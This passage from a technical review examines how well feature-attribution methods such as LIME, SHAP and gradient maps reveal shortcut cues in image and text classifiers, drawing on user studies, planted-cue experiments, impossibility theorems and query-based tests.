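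All of these methods are white-box, so the study's results extend to LIME and Anchors only by inference, though the inference is fairly strong for unknown cues. As with the toy classifier, LIME can't reveal a cue that is missing from the input it explains.

A side experiment in the study also suggests a problem for LIME on images. LIME first divides a picture into segments, and the researchers tried several programs that do this. The programs isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A cue that shares a segment with part of the hand would be hard to distinguish from the hand in LIME's explanation.

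### What 200 participants recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers, with or without explanations. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group of participants about possible superficial cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

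| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (gradient maps) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who received no warning gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. These differences were statistically significant, so the explanations made people more cautious. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so participants did not conclusively reject the flawed classifier. Those who saw influence functions also gave the sound classifier a median rating of 3, so they were no better at telling the two apart.

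The warning helped only the participants who saw concept activation scores, and these participants' median fell to 2. A concept score is labelled with the cue, so a participant who sees a high score for "tag" doesn't have to interpret a coloured map.

In the earlier study of birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to rate dog-breed classifiers using three kinds of gradient map. The median ratings with the three maps were 2, 2 and 3 for the classifier that relied on backgrounds, and 4, 4 and 3 for a normal one. Most participants said the flawed classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants more firmly rejected a classifier that had learned from wrong labels, mostly citing its wrong predictions. A classifier that relies on a superficial cue often makes no visible errors on the examples people see, so they can't use its predictions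 to detect the problem.

A more recent paper, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), reports an online experiment in which people saw explanations with different amounts of extra material, such as the model's accuracy statistics. This material increased support for a model that discriminated by race or gender.

### Tests that include LIME and KernelSHAP

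The study of birds and dogs included black-box methods, but participants never saw the explanations those methods produced. Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the background. LIME scored 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58, while the best of the 15 methods, which was white-box, scored 0.70. On this evidence, the two black-box methods were about as good as most gradient methods at highlighting a large, visible cue. But the network may also have used the animals, so the ideal map may have been the wrong standard.

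The random labels used by Zhou and colleagues avoid that problem. In addition to watermarks, they tried blurring the edges of the photograph, dimming its centre, shifting the colours in a strip and adding noise to a strip. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy and so had to be relying on the alteration. For these networks, the researchers calculated

share = (sum of |sᵢ| in the altered area) / (sum of |sᵢ| in the whole image)

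where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i and the altered area includes every place where the alteration could appear. A faithful explanation should have a share close to 100%.

None of the five methods, of which only LIME was black-box, consistently came close to placing all of its attribution on the altered area. The best, a version of SHAP that uses gradients, averaged 69% when the altered area covered 40% of the image. Spreading attribution evenly would have scored 40%. Performance also depended heavily on the type of alteration. Zhou and colleagues suggest that LIME may miss faint alterations because its segmentation doesn't capture them, and faint cues are the ones people most need help noticing.

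They advise developers to train another classifier with a known cue before explaining the real one, and to check that the planned method finds that cue. An outside tester could do this with a substitute classifier, but the result might not carry over to the real one.

The results for text are better. Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue in collections of short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments:

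- **Single word:** a made-up word decides the label.
- **Word in context:** the made-up word decides the label only if a second one is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two made-up words decide the label by the order in which they appear.

After training on texts with the planted cue, BERT and an older type of network called an LSTM correctly classified at least 99.7% of the texts whose label depended on it. Networks that had never seen the cue got 50% right, so nothing else in the texts could have indicated the label.

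The researchers then measured precision, the share of cue words among the top-ranked words. They looked at the top word for single-word cues and the top two for other cues. The table gives the range of precision across the three collections for LIME, with 3,000 altered copies per text, and for a method that ranks words by gradient size.

| Cue | LIME, BERT | LIME, LSTM | Gradient size, BERT | Gradient size, LSTM |
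|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Word in context | 0.59–0.88 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Ordered pair | 0.71–0.78 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.56 |

LIME almost always ranked a single-word cue first. With two-word cues, it often missed one of the words (a method that always found just one word of the pair would have a precision of 0.5). The gradient method did better than LIME on BERT and usually worse on the LSTM. A tester with only black-box access may not know the type of network, so LIME's steadier performance is an advantage.

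LIME's results depended on its settings. For ordered pairs in long reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.44 with 100 altered copies of each review, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. Replacing words in these copies with a marker for an unknown word worked better on average than deleting them.

Every text in this test contained the cue, and the cues were meaningless strings that anyone would notice at the top of a list. The test therefore shows that LIME can display a cue to a tester who happens to explain a text containing it, but not whether the tester would recognise an ordinary word like "Host" as a problem. None of these studies tested Anchors.

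### Absent cues and false alarms

In the experiment on altered bird photographs, Zhou and colleagues found that explanations were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. When only one class has a watermark, a network can choose the other class because the watermark is missing, so the correct explanation is the empty area where it would have been. LIME covers parts of an image, which can hide a watermark but can't easily add a missing one.

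*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model, using pairs of sentences that differed in one expression of sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attributions scored 0.792 at locating an inserted expression and 0.520 at locating a deleted one. The researchers applied SHAP to the model's internal features, so this too is white-box evidence.

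An explanation method ranks something first even when the text does not contain the cue. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) explained a sentiment classifier's predictions for negative reviews that did not contain the planted cue. LIME's top word for one of them was "then". Another method gave most of the weight to "10" in a review that ended "Rating: 4/10". The researchers had not planted that cue, but a classifier can use a numerical rating to predict sentiment without using the rest of the review.

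Explanations can also point to a cue that the classifier doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images and explained the predictions of sound networks, which ignored it. They compared the resulting maps with the ideal map for a network that relies only on the tag. For dog breeds, the similarity was 0.73 to 0.81, depending on the method. With plain gradients, the sound networks' maps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the maps of networks that relied on the tag (0.71). Someone looking at a highlighted tag could not have told whether the network relied on it. Concept activation was less prone to this error.

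*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) also reported that some attribution methods were more likely than others to rate unimportant features as important. *Feature salience* (2026) used images with watermarks and altered lightness, and concluded that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how much it helps with the task.

In theory, LIME gives a weight near zero to a word the classifier ignores, but sampling noise can still put such a word on its short list of important words. A developer may then remove a harmless feature and leave the real cue in place. A model's owner can also make LIME's explanations hide a cue the model relies on.

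Looking for patterns across many explanations can reduce these risks. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) extracts the segments of sound that explain a classifier's decisions. Several audio-capable language models describe the segments, another language model lists the recurring concepts, and a person checks the list. A written list is easier to judge than highlighted segments, but a false alarm that occurs in every explanation would also appear on it.

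### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, objecting in part to its similarity measures. They invented an ideal explanation method, which always highlighted the right area, and a useless one, which produced random noise. On the measure for unknown cues, the ideal method scored 0.991 and the useless one 0.996. The measure is therefore a very poor guide to how informative an explanation is.

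One proposal replaces the person reading the explanations with a second classifier, which predicts from the explanations whether a network relies on a cue. For each of three cues, researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

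The second classifier, when given heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, a white-box method, was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and 99% to 100% on three-dimensional ones. For the three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

The result shows that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown cue that people fail to notice, but it doesn't yet give a tester a way to use that evidence. The second classifier was trained using 70 networks with the same planted cue, so in that sense the cue was already known. The engineer with the arthritis network has no such collection. Cardozo and colleagues tested heatmaps, influential training examples and concept extraction, none of which was a black-box method.

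### What an attribution can't tell a tester

The experiments leave open whether a better attribution method would solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods cannot reliably answer one of a tester's basic questions, which is whether the score changes when a feature changes a little. The theorems rest on four assumptions:

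- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the score for the input minus the average score over a set of reference inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- **A rich class of models:** the classifier could be any function made of straight-line pieces, as many neural networks are.
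- **A range of values:** the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some reference inputs lie outside the range of interest.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two. LIME does not meet the first, so the theorems don't cover it.

The table shows three invented classifiers whose scores depend only on a watermark's opacity. The scores change linearly between these values. The watermark's opacity is 0.5 in the image to explain and 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 in the four reference images.

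| Opacity | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 (the image) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average over reference images | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| SHAP value of the watermark | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When only one feature is relevant, its SHAP value is the classifier's score for the image minus its average score over the reference images. Classifier A ignores the watermark and classifier B is very sensitive to it, but the watermark's SHAP value is 0 for both. Classifiers A and C behave identically for watermark opacities between 0.4 and 0.6, but the SHAP value is 0 for A and 0.5 for C.

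The proof generalises this. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near the input, then adjust the score further away until the attribution takes whatever value they want. Two classifiers can thus differ in exactly the respect the tester cares about and still have the same attribution for that feature. Suppose a tester uses some rule to decide from the attributions whether a model is sensitive to a feature. The theorem states that

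specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of flagging a model that is sensitive to the feature, specificity is the chance of clearing one that isn't, and both are for the worst case among all the models allowed. A rule that is sure to catch sensitive models at least 90% of the time must therefore wrongly flag some insensitive model at least 90% of the time. A tester who ignored the explanation and flagged 90% of models at random would do as well.

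This guarantee concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a result about the average case. For a simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time.

The researchers also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of them. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. The image result is weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it, because the researchers used single pixels as features instead of patches.

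Shapley values can also fail for words that are either present or absent, a case the theorems don't directly cover. Suppose a classifier gives a post a score of 1 if it contains exactly one of "Posting" and "Host", and 0 otherwise. In a post with both, deleting either word raises the score from 0 to 1. Yet each word has a Shapley value of 0, because adding it first raises the score by 1, adding it second lowers the score by 1, and these effects average to 0.

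When two features carry nearly the same information, like two header words that usually appear together, one model may rely more on the first and an equally accurate model more on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no feature ranking can then be at once faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. A tester can avoid the contradiction by giving up completeness and reporting the two words as tied.

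### Asking the classifier directly

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues limit what a tester can infer from attributions alone. They don't apply to a tester who tests the behaviour in question by querying the classifier. In the watermark example, one extra query with the opacity raised from 0.5 to 0.6 distinguishes classifier A, whose score stays at 0.6, from classifier B, whose score rises to 0.9.

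Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many queries a simple test of this kind needs. The tester tries n random values of the feature and flags the classifier if the score ever moves by more than a chosen amount. This never flags a classifier whose score doesn't change. For a single feature, the chance of catching one that is sensitive to it is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the size of the change in the feature, ε is the smallest change in score that matters, and L is a limit on how steeply the score can change. Without this limit, the score could jump at a single value and return immediately, and random queries would almost certainly miss the jump. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 queries give a 90% chance of detection.

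The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90% of models that are sensitive to them. That is four times as many as LIME normally uses for one explanation, but the queries test specifically whether a model is sensitive to those features, and the test has a known error rate.

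The test requires the tester to name the features and the size of the change in advance. UNMASK's edits work the same way. They measure the effect of a particular cue, so they can also give a negative result, as they did for sentiment words. An attribution can be useful at this stage even if it doesn't answer the question by itself. If LIME ranks "Posting" first, the tester can delete the word from a few hundred posts and count how many labels change.
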